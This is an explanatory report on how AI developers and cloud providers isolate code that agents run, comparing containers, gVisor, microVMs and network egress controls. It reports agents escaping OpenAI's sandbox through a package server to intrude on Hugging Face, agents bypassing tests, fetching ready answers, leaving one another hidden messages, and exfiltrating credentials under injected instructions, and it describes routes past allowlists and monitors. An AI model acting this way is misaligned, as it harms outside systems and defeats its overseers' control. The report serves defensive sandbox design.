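# How AI labs isolate the systems they train and test, and why strong isolation came late

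## Sandboxes, isolation levels and network boundaries

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program can reach outside systems only as far as the people who set it up allow. AI developers use sandboxes to run the code that their models write during training and capability tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models in an internal security test got out of their sandbox, reached the public internet and then broke into servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

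In a typical run, meaning one attempt by a model at one task, the model receives a bug description and access to a shell, a text interface for typing commands to a computer that holds a copy of the faulty software. It reads some files, finds that a library is missing, and installs it with a package manager, a tool that downloads ready-made software from a registry such as PyPI, Python's public registry. It edits the code, runs it, reads the error, edits again and stops. Then a separate program scores the attempt. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system at Amazon that extracts the model's changes, applies them to a clean copy of the software in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The clean copy matters because a model with a shell can tamper with the tests as well as the software. An earlier agent at Amazon had used a configuration file to bypass the tests.

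The model itself runs outside the sandbox, on servers with graphics processors, and only its commands go into the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built its open-source testing framework Inspect on this separation, as it explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. When code gets out of a sandbox, the model's weights therefore normally stay where they were, but the model can now run commands on machines outside the sandbox.

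Reinforcement learning needs many sandboxes because the model learns from a great many runs, with developers rewarding the successful ones so that it does more of what worked. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each attempt usually gets a fresh environment, which is destroyed when the attempt ends. Yan and colleagues count 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training jobs, with a peak of 11,858 at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single job at the Chinese developer DeepSeek may request 32,000 sandboxes, and that one production unit has held more than 380,000 at once. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 10,000 in parallel for an agent that operates phones and computers through their screens. Most of these sandboxes sit idle most of the time. In the Amazon jobs that Yan and colleagues sampled,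 sandboxes spent 74 to 91 per cent of their lives waiting for the model's next command. Operators therefore want sandboxes that cost little to keep open, and stronger isolation usually costs more.

Some tests also remove protections that a released model would have. Products come with filters that block dangerous requests, but in a test of hacking ability, a blocked request doesn't show whether the model could have carried it out. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it ran ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, without its product filters to estimate the upper limit of a model's ability. AISI can likewise disable built-in filters when it tests a developer's model. There is good reason to remove the filters, but the sandbox then has to prevent harm that they might have stopped, in tests that ask a model to break into something.

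### Isolation levels

Levels of isolation differ in what the model's code shares with the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Programs can use these only by sending the kernel requests, known as system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles a system call can give a program control of the whole machine.

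**Ordinary process.** The simplest arrangement runs the model's command as a new process on the host. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, started with it in a public talk on 1 July 2026 that went up through the levels of agent sandboxes, as the technology news site The Stack reported. Code run this way shares the host's kernel, files and network connection, and has the rights of the user who launched it. It can read that user's documents or contact a website without exploiting a flaw, and needs one only to gain full control of the machine. Inspect offers this arrangement under the name "local", which the framework's documentation, AISI's *Sandboxing*, describes as no sandbox.

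**Container.** A container is a process with a restricted view of the machine. Linux hides other processes, files and networks from it, limits its memory and processor time, and can refuse it selected system calls. The host and all its containers share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out. Refusing more system calls reduces the risk, but the developers of gVisor, an alternative described next, object that such a filter must fit the program closely, and that one loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. A close fit is hard to achieve for a model that may install and run nearly anything. Kernel flaws can also cause trouble without an attack. Huang and colleagues report that an agent's text search, started from the top of the file system, triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

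Google's open-source gVisor handles a container's system calls itself, so few reach the host kernel. If a program inside requests its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the host kernel. When a request needs something from the host, gVisor makes its own call from a short permitted list and never passes the program's call through. gVisor still runs on the host kernel, but an attacker now needs two flaws, one in each, and gVisor's developers stress that gVisor and the kernel share no code. Linux features that the developers have not rebuilt do not work, and programs that make many system calls run slower.

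**MicroVM.** A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts fast and gives each sandbox its own kernel. Processor features keep that kernel separate from the host's. Even if the model's code takes over the sandbox's kernel completely, it controls nothing outside the sandbox. The sandbox and the host still share the physical machine and the software that runs virtual machines: the hypervisor, the monitor program that manages each microVM, and the emulated disks and network cards. *SideKernel* (2026) likewise argues that code must break out of the monitor to reach the host. A machine can hold fewer microVMs than containers; DeepSeek's figures are up to 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on one machine.

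Specialists disagree about how microVMs compare with gVisor. Bhardwaj called microVMs the clear winner, while granting that they do not make escape impossible. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the host code behind an imitation device can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer. Neither source is disinterested, since gVisor's developers are writing about their own product and Bhardwaj was presenting his employer's choice. Neither argument is based on a count of real escapes. More importantly for training and testing, they agree that with either design an attacker must first defeat a layer that serves only the one sandbox, and that a plain container has no such layer.

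**Full virtual machine.** This imitates a complete computer and can run an unmodified commercial operating system. It shares the same things with the host as a microVM, and the same software has to fail for code to escape, but it imitates more devices, so there is more code that may contain a flaw. Developers may choose it for the software it can run. Huang and colleagues use full virtual machines for Android and graphical software, and place them at the same level of isolation as microVMs. AISI, however, recommends full virtual machines for high-risk tests because of their isolation.

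**Physically separate network.** No cable or radio link joins the test machines to any other network, an arrangement commonly called an air gap. Code may still take over its host, but nothing can leave unless a person makes a mistake, such as plugging in a cable or carrying out the wrong file. A looser version uses a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that this is standard practice in high-security tests. Inspect can run on air-gapped machines if testers build the software images and download the tools beforehand. But the model normally runs on other servers and sends its commands in, so either the separate network has to include those servers or one path must stay open for commands and their output.

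### The network boundary

All but the last of these levels limit what code can do to its host but do not restrict whom it can contact. A microVM with an open internet connection protects the host machine but not people online, so AISI classifies host isolation and network isolation separately, along with a third axis for the tools a model may use.

Network isolation starts with rules on egress, the traffic leaving a sandbox. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, documents a detailed set of these rules in *Sandbox Network Isolation*. Its platform denies egress by default, so a sandbox without network settings can reach only the cluster's directory of machine names and the other machines in its own run. The location of the rules also matters. Amazon's outbound rules operate inside each sandbox's own slice of the network, where the sandbox's code cannot ordinarily change them. But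 that code runs with administrator rights on a kernel it shares with the host, so a serious kernel flaw could defeat both the container and its traffic rules. In one of METR's stricter settings, the virtual machine has no network card, and a relay carries its connections to a proxy (an intermediary server) outside it.

Few useful tasks work with all network access blocked, so operators add an allowlist, the list of destinations that a sandbox may contact. Huang and colleagues set a separate allowlist for each task. Their example allows PyPI, the registry for Python packages, and blocks NPM, the registry for JavaScript packages. METR's proxy also restricts what a sandbox may send to the hosts on its list. It accepts only requests that fetch data from ordinary hosts, and it lets a model copy a project from the code-hosting site GitHub but not upload changes. METR admits that this does not stop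 all data from leaving, because the address of a request can itself carry information.

Operators can also keep sandboxes from contacting outside hosts directly. A package mirror is an internal server that supplies software packages in place of public registries. A web cache similarly delivers web pages through an intermediate server under central rules. OpenAI's research sandboxes used both, depending on the task. Credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, are best kept outside the sandbox. On METR's platform, the program that runs the test sits outside the sandbox and handles access to the model. If a task requires a website login, the proxy can add it to the outgoing request so that the model's code never receives it.

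There are practical reasons to leave openings in a sandbox. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that installs the tools it needs while it works, so the researchers can use one shared image where other systems prepare one per task. Blocking the network can also distort scores. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions under different conditions, 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when outbound traffic was denied. Test results therefore depend partly on the boundary, and Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that nobody can interpret a result without knowing where the boundary was.

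Each service that a sandbox may contact has its own network connections, which creates a weakness that is easy to overlook. Suppose a sandbox may contact only a package mirror, and a firewall drops all other traffic. If the model requests a package that the mirror doesn't hold, the mirror, which needs internet access to obtain new packages, fetches it from the public registry and passes it to the sandbox. A sandbox "without internet access" has then received material from the internet without breaking any rule. If a flaw in the mirror also lets the sender of a request choose any address to fetch from, the sandbox can reach the whole internet through the mirror, while the only traffic visible at the firewall is permitted traffic between two internal machines.

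Both parts of the example have happened. Huang and colleagues found that agents at DeepSeek, looking for ready-made answers to their tasks, obtained code hosted on GitHub through package proxies that were working as intended. At OpenAI, agents exploited a flaw in the package server to make it send internet requests on their behalf, which was the first stage of the July 2026 intrusion. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented either incident, because the requests went through a connection that the operators had allowed. Keirstead told The Stack that agents should instead ask a human or another agent to place packages in a read-only location. That would close the route through the package server. But no person could answer requests from 10,000 sandboxes, so the practical version for training is probably a fixed set of packages, chosen beforehand and served by a machine with no internet access.

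### Escape, misconfiguration and granted access

When a model reaches a system outside its sandbox, it makes a great difference whether there was a working boundary in the way.

In an escape, a model gets through a working boundary, usually by exploiting a flaw. The July 2026 intrusion was an escape. OpenAI reports that its outbound controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and that the agent then got around the controls through the package server.

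A system can cross a misconfigured boundary without having to break through it. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled "egress-denied" and found that all of them could reach the internet. The label had no effect by itself, because only a modified version of the software that creates the sandboxes installed the blocking rules. AISI warns users about a similar problem in Inspect. The container configuration that Inspect generates turns the network off, but if a tester supplies a configuration file, perhaps only to set a memory limit, that file completely replaces the generated one. The container then gets Docker's default setting, which allows outbound internet access. The isolation level can also be weaker than a tester expects. Under METR's default setting, a task that does not name a stronger option may run in a plain container, and METR tells users not to assume that gVisor is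 active without checking.

Granted access means that the operator deliberately gave the model access to the internet. METR's platform lets users do this explicitly, but for tests of hacking ability METR wants internet access off unless the terms of the particular test include it. If a model with granted access harms an outside system, no barrier has failed. The decision to grant access needs examining, as does whether anyone was watching how the model used it.

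The case of DeepSeek's package proxies is hard to classify. The agents used a permitted service for a purpose its operators had not intended, without breaking anything or taking advantage of a faulty setting. This comes closest to granted access, though the operators had granted more than they realised.

A stronger isolation level helps mainly against escapes. The best way to catch misconfiguration is to test the boundary from inside before a run starts. Amazon's grading sandboxes now check their own outbound access against the declared setting, and the software applies the label "egress-denied" only if it installs the matching rules. METR acknowledges that its platform does not yet run such a check automatically, and asks users to inspect the final settings by hand before a sensitive run. For access that a model has been granted, METR lets a human approve the model's individual actions live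 and stop the run.

### Hardened isolation

Hardened isolation, in the sense that the following sections use, has three requirements:

- Untrusted code runs behind its own kernel or an equivalent barrier.
- A second, independent layer denies outbound traffic by default.
- Sandboxes share no writable services and no credentials.

The first requirement excludes plain containers but allows gVisor, microVMs and full virtual machines. In the second, "independent" means that code cannot switch off the block even after taking over the sandbox or the host. The third deals with contact between runs. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the package server, and they used it to leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw.

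Amazon's system does not meet the first requirement, and Yan and colleagues explicitly do not claim to protect against malicious code in a neighbouring container. METR's strict setting comes much closer, at least in its design. It runs the code inside gVisor or a virtual machine, and a proxy outside handles access to named hosts and can add logins to outgoing requests. A test that needs the whole live internet cannot meet the second requirement under any design, and its safety depends on how closely people watch the run and how quickly they can end it.

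## How cloud providers and AI products isolate code run for customers

Cloud providers were running untrusted code on shared machines years before AI agents existed. Customers upload programs the provider has never seen, and one physical machine runs many customers' programs at once. If one customer's code escapes, it can read another customer's data, and the provider is accountable to a paying client. Providers therefore isolated customers from one another early on, using separate kernels or an equivalent barrier. Their systems are a useful comparison for the sandboxes in which AI developers train and test models, because they show what engineers could build by about 2020 and what resources that took.

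Providers run different customers' programs on the same machine because it saves money. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain the calculation in *Firecracker* for Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. Amazon wants each program to get the resources it needs nearly all the time (for example, 99.99 per cent), so it must own enough hardware for near-peak demand, but its income follows average demand. The more unrelated programs share a machine, the less often they are all busy together, and the ratio of near-peak to average demand falls roughly with the square root of their number. Programs from a single customer tend to be busy at the same moments, so they behave almost like one large program. Most of the saving therefore comes from having different customers share a machine, which also makes it more damaging if a program escapes its isolation.

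### Amazon's Firecracker

Lambda first ran each customer's programs in separate containers inside a virtual machine for that customer, so Amazon never relied on containers alone to separate customers. Its engineers were still dissatisfied, partly because virtual machines of a fixed size were hard to fill without waste. Containers also need a filter that tightly limits which system calls a program can make, which was impractical for Lambda because it accepts any Linux program. A typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needs 224 different calls.

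Giving every program its own virtual machine would have solved both problems, but the standard software for this, QEMU, used too much memory. A Lambda program can be as small as 128 megabytes, so a server with a terabyte of memory has room for about 8,000 of them. In Amazon's measurements, QEMU added about 131 megabytes to each virtual machine, so the overhead alone would fill the server. Firecracker, which Amazon wrote to replace QEMU, added about 3 megabytes to each, or about 24 gigabytes for all 8,000.

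Amazon achieved this mostly by leaving out features. QEMU imitates more than 40 hardware devices, while Firecracker imitates little more than a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Firecracker can't run Windows without major changes. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, which also gives an attacker less code in which to find a flaw. Both still depend on the part of the Linux kernel that manages virtual machines, which adds another 120,000 lines.

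A Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds, and one host can create up to 150 of them per second. Starting one is still too slow when a user is waiting, so each Lambda server keeps a few microVMs already running. The number of spares it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the start-up time, so at 125 milliseconds one spare is enough for eight new microVMs a second. Faster starts reduce the number of spares, which saves memory. Disk and network access slowed more. In the 2020 tests, a microVM managed about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and about 15 gigabits per second of network traffic where the host reached 44. Agache and colleagues considered this adequate for Lambda and expected to improve it.

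Amazon also runs each Firecracker process, which manages a microVM, inside another sandbox that permits only 24 system calls, in case a customer's code takes over the process. On Lambda's servers it switched off hyperthreading, a processor feature that runs two programs on one core at once, because one program can sometimes infer the other's data from small differences in timing. Switching it off reduces computing capacity, and Agache and colleagues accept that operators in less demanding settings may decide against such measures.

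Amazon began moving Lambda's customers to Firecracker in 2018 and released the code as open source that December. By 2020 Lambda was handling trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers. The performance figures come from Amazon's own engineers, who published the scripts and data behind them. Their security argument is harder to check because it depends on the reasoning above and on testing, and they concede that isolation, unlike memory use, is hard to quantify.

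### gVisor and its measured costs

Google's gVisor instead handles a program's system calls itself, so each sandbox doesn't need its own virtual machine. Google Cloud promoted it as having less fixed overhead than a full virtual machine, because a gVisor sandbox can take and release memory as an ordinary process does. But each system call takes longer. Google's own service for running small programs on demand was using gVisor by 2019.

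*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much longer system calls take in gVisor than in an ordinary container. It timed three versions of a simple request for the time of day, each involving more parts of the system. An ordinary container took 0.29 microseconds. gVisor took 0.63 microseconds when it could handle the request alone, about 6 when it had to call the host kernel, and about 45 when it had to go through the separate helper process that opens files for it. The last route is slow because gVisor's developers barred its main part from opening files on the host, a common path for attacks.

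The rest of their results follow the same pattern. Opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container, but only 12 times as long if the file was in gVisor's internal memory. Large downloads were 2.8 times slower, and memory allocation was 2.5 times slower. Loading common Python libraries from outside the sandbox usually took two to four times as long, while loading them from internal memory was sometimes faster than in a container. Starting and removing a sandbox took 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.0 for a container. An agent that installs packages and runs tests opens many files, so where the operator stores them can matter more for speed than whether the operator uses gVisor.

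These numbers are out of date. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a faster way to intercept system calls, replacing a method that used a Linux debugging feature. gVisor's *Performance Guide* recommends the new method, but most of its charts still show the old one, which is the slowest. The guide also distinguishes slowdowns inherent in the design, such as the extra handling of each system call, from those that better code could remove, such as those in gVisor's network software. gVisor doesn't slow down pure calculation, because the processor executes the program's instructions directly.

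Companies that run gVisor in production report much smaller losses than the laboratory ratios suggest. gVisor's *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021) reports that at Ant, a Chinese payments group, an intercepted system call took about 800 nanoseconds, against about 70 for a normal one. Yet one group of applications, a quarter of the total, lost less than 3 per cent overall, because most programs spend little of their time on system calls.

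Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, describe how Tencent, the Chinese technology company, made gVisor its default sandbox for training agents and now runs millions of these sandboxes a day. To find out whether gVisor changed the results of the tasks, they ran 74,379 coding cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. The containers produced the correct result in 86.78 per cent of cases. gVisor began at 85.18 per cent and reached 86.91 per cent after Tencent's engineers fixed the problems they found.

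The slight lead for gVisor is probably noise, since Tan and colleagues mention tests whose outcome varies from run to run. On one small set of 89 terminal tasks, gVisor remained about two points behind. Some of the flaws also used a lot of computing resources while they lasted. One made an idle terminal program use almost an entire processor core in each agent's sandbox. The comparison covers correctness and provides little information about speed, but it weakens the objection that agents need too wide a variety of software to run in anything except a plain container.

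Tencent's engineers preferred gVisor to microVMs partly because gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need direct access to the physical hardware. Amazon did move Lambda to whole physical servers when it adopted Firecracker. That is easy for a company that owns its data centres, but a developer that rents virtual machines from a cloud provider would have to rent different, more expensive ones.

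### Agent sandboxes in 2026

Both designs now run agents commercially. Abhishek Bhardwaj, the engineer whose talk on agent sandboxes favoured microVMs, developed an open-source sandbox called Arrakis before he joined OpenAI. Vaughan (2026), summarising a comparative study of agent sandboxes, lists Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox as using microVMs and Daytona as using ordinary containers. This account is second-hand and suppliers can change their designs, but it suggests that two services with the same description may differ in whether a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape.

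A similar gap exists in Agent Sandbox, a project that creates and manages sandboxes for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers across many machines. Its documentation presents gVisor as an addition for operators who run untrusted code. An operator who installs only the basic version gets the management features without that barrier.

Docker, whose tools made containers popular, also offers sandboxes for coding agents. When one of these sandboxes runs Google's Gemini agent, it ignores the user's personal configuration on the host. It also turns off the agent's permission requests and built-in sandbox, on the grounds that Docker's sandbox already provides the isolation. Turning these off makes unattended work much more convenient, but it removes an inner layer that might have helped if Docker's sandbox failed.

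OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells customers that build agents to run them in isolated machines such as virtual machines, to use separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data, and to allow outbound traffic only to approved addresses. This comes close to hardened isolation, although the advice about traffic doesn't specify a second, independent layer. Bhardwaj defended a similar order of priorities in his July 2026 talk. According to The Stack, he argued that engineers can hide slow performance with technical tricks but can't hide a breach, and that a company struggles to win back trust afterwards.

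### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *How we contain Claude across products*, an unusually detailed comparison of its own products. The paper starts from the greatest damage an agent could do and considers two ways to limit that damage. A company can supervise what the agent does, usually by asking the user for permission, or restrict what the agent can reach. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw. Most requests were probably routine, so this doesn't prove that users approved many harmful ones. But Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows, and a check that almost always ends in approval offers little protection against the rare dangerous command.

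For its chat service, claude.ai, Anthropic runs code in gVisor containers on its own servers and gives each session a temporary file system. Claude has no access to the user's computer, so the main danger is to Anthropic's infrastructure and to other customers. Cloud providers face the same problem, and Anthropic solved it with a tool they had already tested. Before launch, Anthropic's engineers spent most of their effort on the network settings and internal services around gVisor.

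Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's own machine, where it needs the user's files and tools. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users grew tired of the requests within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox based on operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write to the project folder without asking, but blocks network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84 per cent. That figure measures convenience rather than safety, but fewer requests also help safety because users can give more attention to those that remain. The agent's commands still use the computer's own kernel, so the sandbox is a weaker barrier than gVisor or a virtual machine.

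Anthropic has also added a model that reviews commands in place of the user. It stops about 83 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. Because it misses some unwanted actions, Anthropic recommends using it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with instructions that looked routine but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. The defences Anthropic built into the model check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them would have prevented this. Claude Code's sandbox generally lets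 the agent read files, so blocking outgoing requests matters most in such a case.

Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to judge whether a command was safe, so it put the agent in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. On the user's computer, the virtual machine can access only the folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a limited token that Anthropic can cancel separately.

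In the first version, the virtual machine also contained the agent loop, the program that sends the user's request to the model, receives the model's next command, has it executed and returns the result. This was more secure because no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to run a command without the sandbox. Claude Code does have such a program, and a misleading instruction or a careless approval can cause it to run a command outside the sandbox. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't even help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop outside and kept running code inside.

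Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of any code the agent runs. That is true as long as the outer loop sends all such code into the virtual machine. But the change puts a program that handles the model's output back on the user's computer, and a flaw in that program would now be outside the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved some locally installed tools out of the virtual machine, partly because they had to work with other programs on the computer. It treats these tools like any other software that the user or their company's administrator installs.

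### Where Anthropic's boundaries failed

According to Anthropic, its systems failed in the parts it had written itself, not in the established parts. gVisor, the virtual machine software and the kernel's filter for system calls had survived years of attacks before Anthropic used them. The serious leak from Cowork went through a proxy that Anthropic had built to enforce its allowlist. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers also reported three flaws in Claude Code's start-up process, which read settings from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic now delays this step until the user agrees.

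This is good evidence for reviewing home-made parts first, but it comes from one company and a handful of incidents. The proxy is also an awkward example, because an established proxy with the same rule would have let the same data out. Anthropic's proxy worked as designed, but Anthropic had misunderstood what an allowlist controls.

Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which the product needs to contact the model. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files through the API to an attacker's account. The proxy let the uploads through because it checked only their destination, which was permitted. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants every function of the service behind it. Allowing the API had therefore allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. The package servers at DeepSeek and OpenAI presented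 a similar problem.

Anthropic fixed the leak by adding another proxy, which accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. It rejects a request that uses an attacker's key, even though the destination is the same. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. But code that gained full control of the virtual machine's kernel might be able to interfere with the proxy, so the fix is stronger against misleading instructions than against a successful attack on the system. For this reason, Anthropic keeps two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms outside that kernel.

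Isolation can also prevent security staff from watching for attacks. Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to look for suspicious programs and connections. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process on the host, and the software can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event records afterwards, but admits that this doesn't replace live monitoring. An operator that strengthens a sandbox may therefore also need to build new monitoring. This is somewhat easier on a developer's own servers, where the developer can record commands as they pass from the model to the sandbox, though these records don't show everything a program does once it is running.

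### OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in the cloud or on the user's own computer. When the cloud version launched in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave each agent its own container, preloaded with the user's code and without internet access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases in the current cloud version. During setup, the container can use the network to install software the user has specified. The agent then runs offline unless the user has allowed internet access. Codex provides passwords and other secrets for setup and removes them before the agent starts.

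With this arrangement, most tasks don't need a live package server. The agent can't misuse the network connection or leak the secrets, because both are gone by the time it runs. The arrangement is less flexible, though, because someone has to know in advance which packages the task will need. Setup is also still risky, since newly installed software can run while both the network and the secrets are available.

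OpenAI's use of the word "container" doesn't make clear whether each agent has its own kernel. Agache and colleagues point out that engineers use the word both for a way of packaging software and for the Linux features that usually isolate it, so a service can package software as containers and run each one in a microVM.

When Codex runs on a user's computer, it relies on the operating system to enforce its limits, as Claude Code does. By default it has no network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. Within the project, it can't change the version history or its own settings, because such changes might weaken later restrictions. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the same main reason for these limits as Anthropic does, which is that users get tired of confirming every small action. It adds that users can trust the enforced limits instead of the agent's intentions.

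Codex's network settings leave room for mistakes. A user who turns on network access gets unrestricted outbound connections unless they also turn on a separate network proxy, which is off by default. Once on, the proxy blocks every destination the user hasn't allowed. It also checks whether an allowed domain name leads to an address on a private network, but OpenAI warns that an attacker who controls the name might change the address after the check. OpenAI recommends that users who face that danger add outbound controls at a lower level, which would come closer to the independent network block that hardened isolation requires.

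Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox when he joined the team in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give the agent full access. OpenAI then built its own sandbox. InfoQ (2026) describes a later redesign that runs commands under special Windows accounts with few rights and controls their network access through the firewall. OpenAI now prefers this version but keeps a fallback that uses a restricted form of the user's own account. Windows lacked a ready-made tool for isolating the agent, so even a well-funded developer needed time to add isolation.

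OpenAI argues that restricting agents is not enough, because security teams also need to see what agents do and why. Codex can send records of commands, approvals and results to a company's own monitoring system, but only if an administrator or user turns this on.

Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, leaves more of the choice to the user. According to its documentation, users enable the sandbox with a command option or a setting. On macOS, the default profile blocks writing outside the project folder and allows most other operations. Users can choose a container instead. The strongest option, gVisor, is also among the hardest to set up. It works only on Linux, and the user has to install it, configure Docker for it and select it by name, because Gemini CLI doesn't detect it automatically. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a similar range of options for Claude Code,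 up to a separate virtual machine, and stresses that isolation matters most when the agent works unattended.

### Customers as a reason for isolation

Cloud products have to protect customers from one another, whereas tools on a personal computer mainly protect users from their own agents. Cloud suppliers have generally chosen stronger barriers. According to the conference organiser's summary of his talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Bhardwaj warned that an escape on a shared cloud machine could expose another user's data. According to the same summary, research and product systems have the same need for security and reliability but different performance goals.

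A research cluster lacks the commercial pressure that shaped Lambda and claude.ai. All its sandboxes belong to the developer, so an escape from one into another exposes no paying customer's data. Amazon applied similar reasoning in its original design for Lambda, which used containers to separate programs belonging to the same customer and virtual machines to separate customers. A developer that runs only its own experiments is like a single customer, so containers might seem sufficient.

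This may help explain weaker isolation in research, but it can't be a general rule, since Tencent chose gVisor for training. The reasoning also covers only those who share the machine. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, even though Hugging Face had no sandbox on OpenAI's research cluster.

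## OpenAI's research sandboxes before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's research environment was a system of this kind, with one owner and no paying customers. Models in training and models under test used the same service, which OpenAI calls "container-as-a-service". The service created a separate container for each run, typically with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. Most public information about the service comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, after the intrusion. The report covers OpenAI's own conduct, and outsiders have checked only part of it.

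### The container service and its package server

The service controlled a container's network connections separately from the container itself, and the rules varied by dataset or kind of work. OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet access or no tools, while others could install packages or do limited browsing. Containers got their software from an internal package server running Artifactory. OpenAI could also switch on a web cache for work that required web pages.

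OpenAI says it used the package server so that agents could install necessary software with less direct contact with the outside, and because it made the work more reliable, presumably because thousands of containers no longer depended on a public registry. According to OpenAI, its network controls "balanced security and utility based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". It says the risks it had in mind were uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and too little information about what a model was doing on the network. It doesn't list an attack on the package server itself, which suggests it was planning for agents that might contact the wrong website and gave less thought to agents that might break into a machine they could reach.

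Many runs logged in to the package server with the same credential. They all appeared as the same user, which undermined the aim of tracing a model's network activity. OpenAI's timeline calls this a "reader" credential, but agents could also use it to leave files on the server. Hardened isolation excludes both shared credentials and shared services that sandboxes can write to, and OpenAI's setup had both.

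Security specialists criticised this design soon after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting by the technology site TechCrunch, cites several who blamed OpenAI's setup more than the unknown flaw in the server. Martin Boone called the incident human error and said he would expect an isolated test to have no physical connection to the internet. Dan Guido, the founder of the security company Trail of Bits, considered it a failure of isolation that happened while the models' safeguards were off. Jason Keirstead told The Stack that access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading software, and favoured a read-only store of packages.

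The Hungarian article also describes the test environment as badly configured. OpenAI (2026) stated on 28 July that the test gave models no direct internet access, and its later account of a blocked connection attempt supports this. The boundary seems to have worked as OpenAI set it up. The remaining criticism is that the design was flawed, because a test of hacking ability should not include a server with its own internet connection.

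The complaint is convincing for ExploitGym, a hacking test. It had a fixed list of 898 tasks, so OpenAI could have loaded the software for them in advance, although agents would then have lacked any tool that nobody had thought to include. Training covers a much wider range of tasks, and a fixed set of packages would have restricted it more. Because training and ExploitGym used the same service, the test had an opening that other work probably needed more.

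### The talk of 1 July

On 1 July, the OpenAI engineer Bhardwaj (2026) gave a conference talk, *From fork() to Fleet*, on how to contain agents. Agents already controlled the package server by then, but OpenAI did not yet know it. Bhardwaj advised anyone building sandboxes to use microVMs from the start. He worked on the team that provides infrastructure for reinforcement learning and for the untrusted code that runs in ChatGPT and the cloud version of Codex. He said that in research, a badly aligned model that gained full control of a machine could attack OpenAI's infrastructure or release the model's weights.

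He preferred microVMs to containers and gVisor partly because models are getting better at attacks. He thought that models of the GPT-5.6 generation could search bug reports and try to combine a flaw in gVisor with one in the host's kernel. He acknowledged that attackers have also escaped from virtual machines and expected more escapes as models improve, but he thought the necessary combination of flaws was much harder to find.

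Bhardwaj also described drawbacks of microVMs. Each switch between the sandbox and the host takes processor time. The host can't reclaim memory that a microVM no longer uses until the system inside releases it. A sandbox that needs direct access to a graphics processor can't share it with others. Researchers want to run as many attempts in parallel as possible, so the memory problem matters more in research than in a product, where Bhardwaj's main concern was how fast a sandbox starts.

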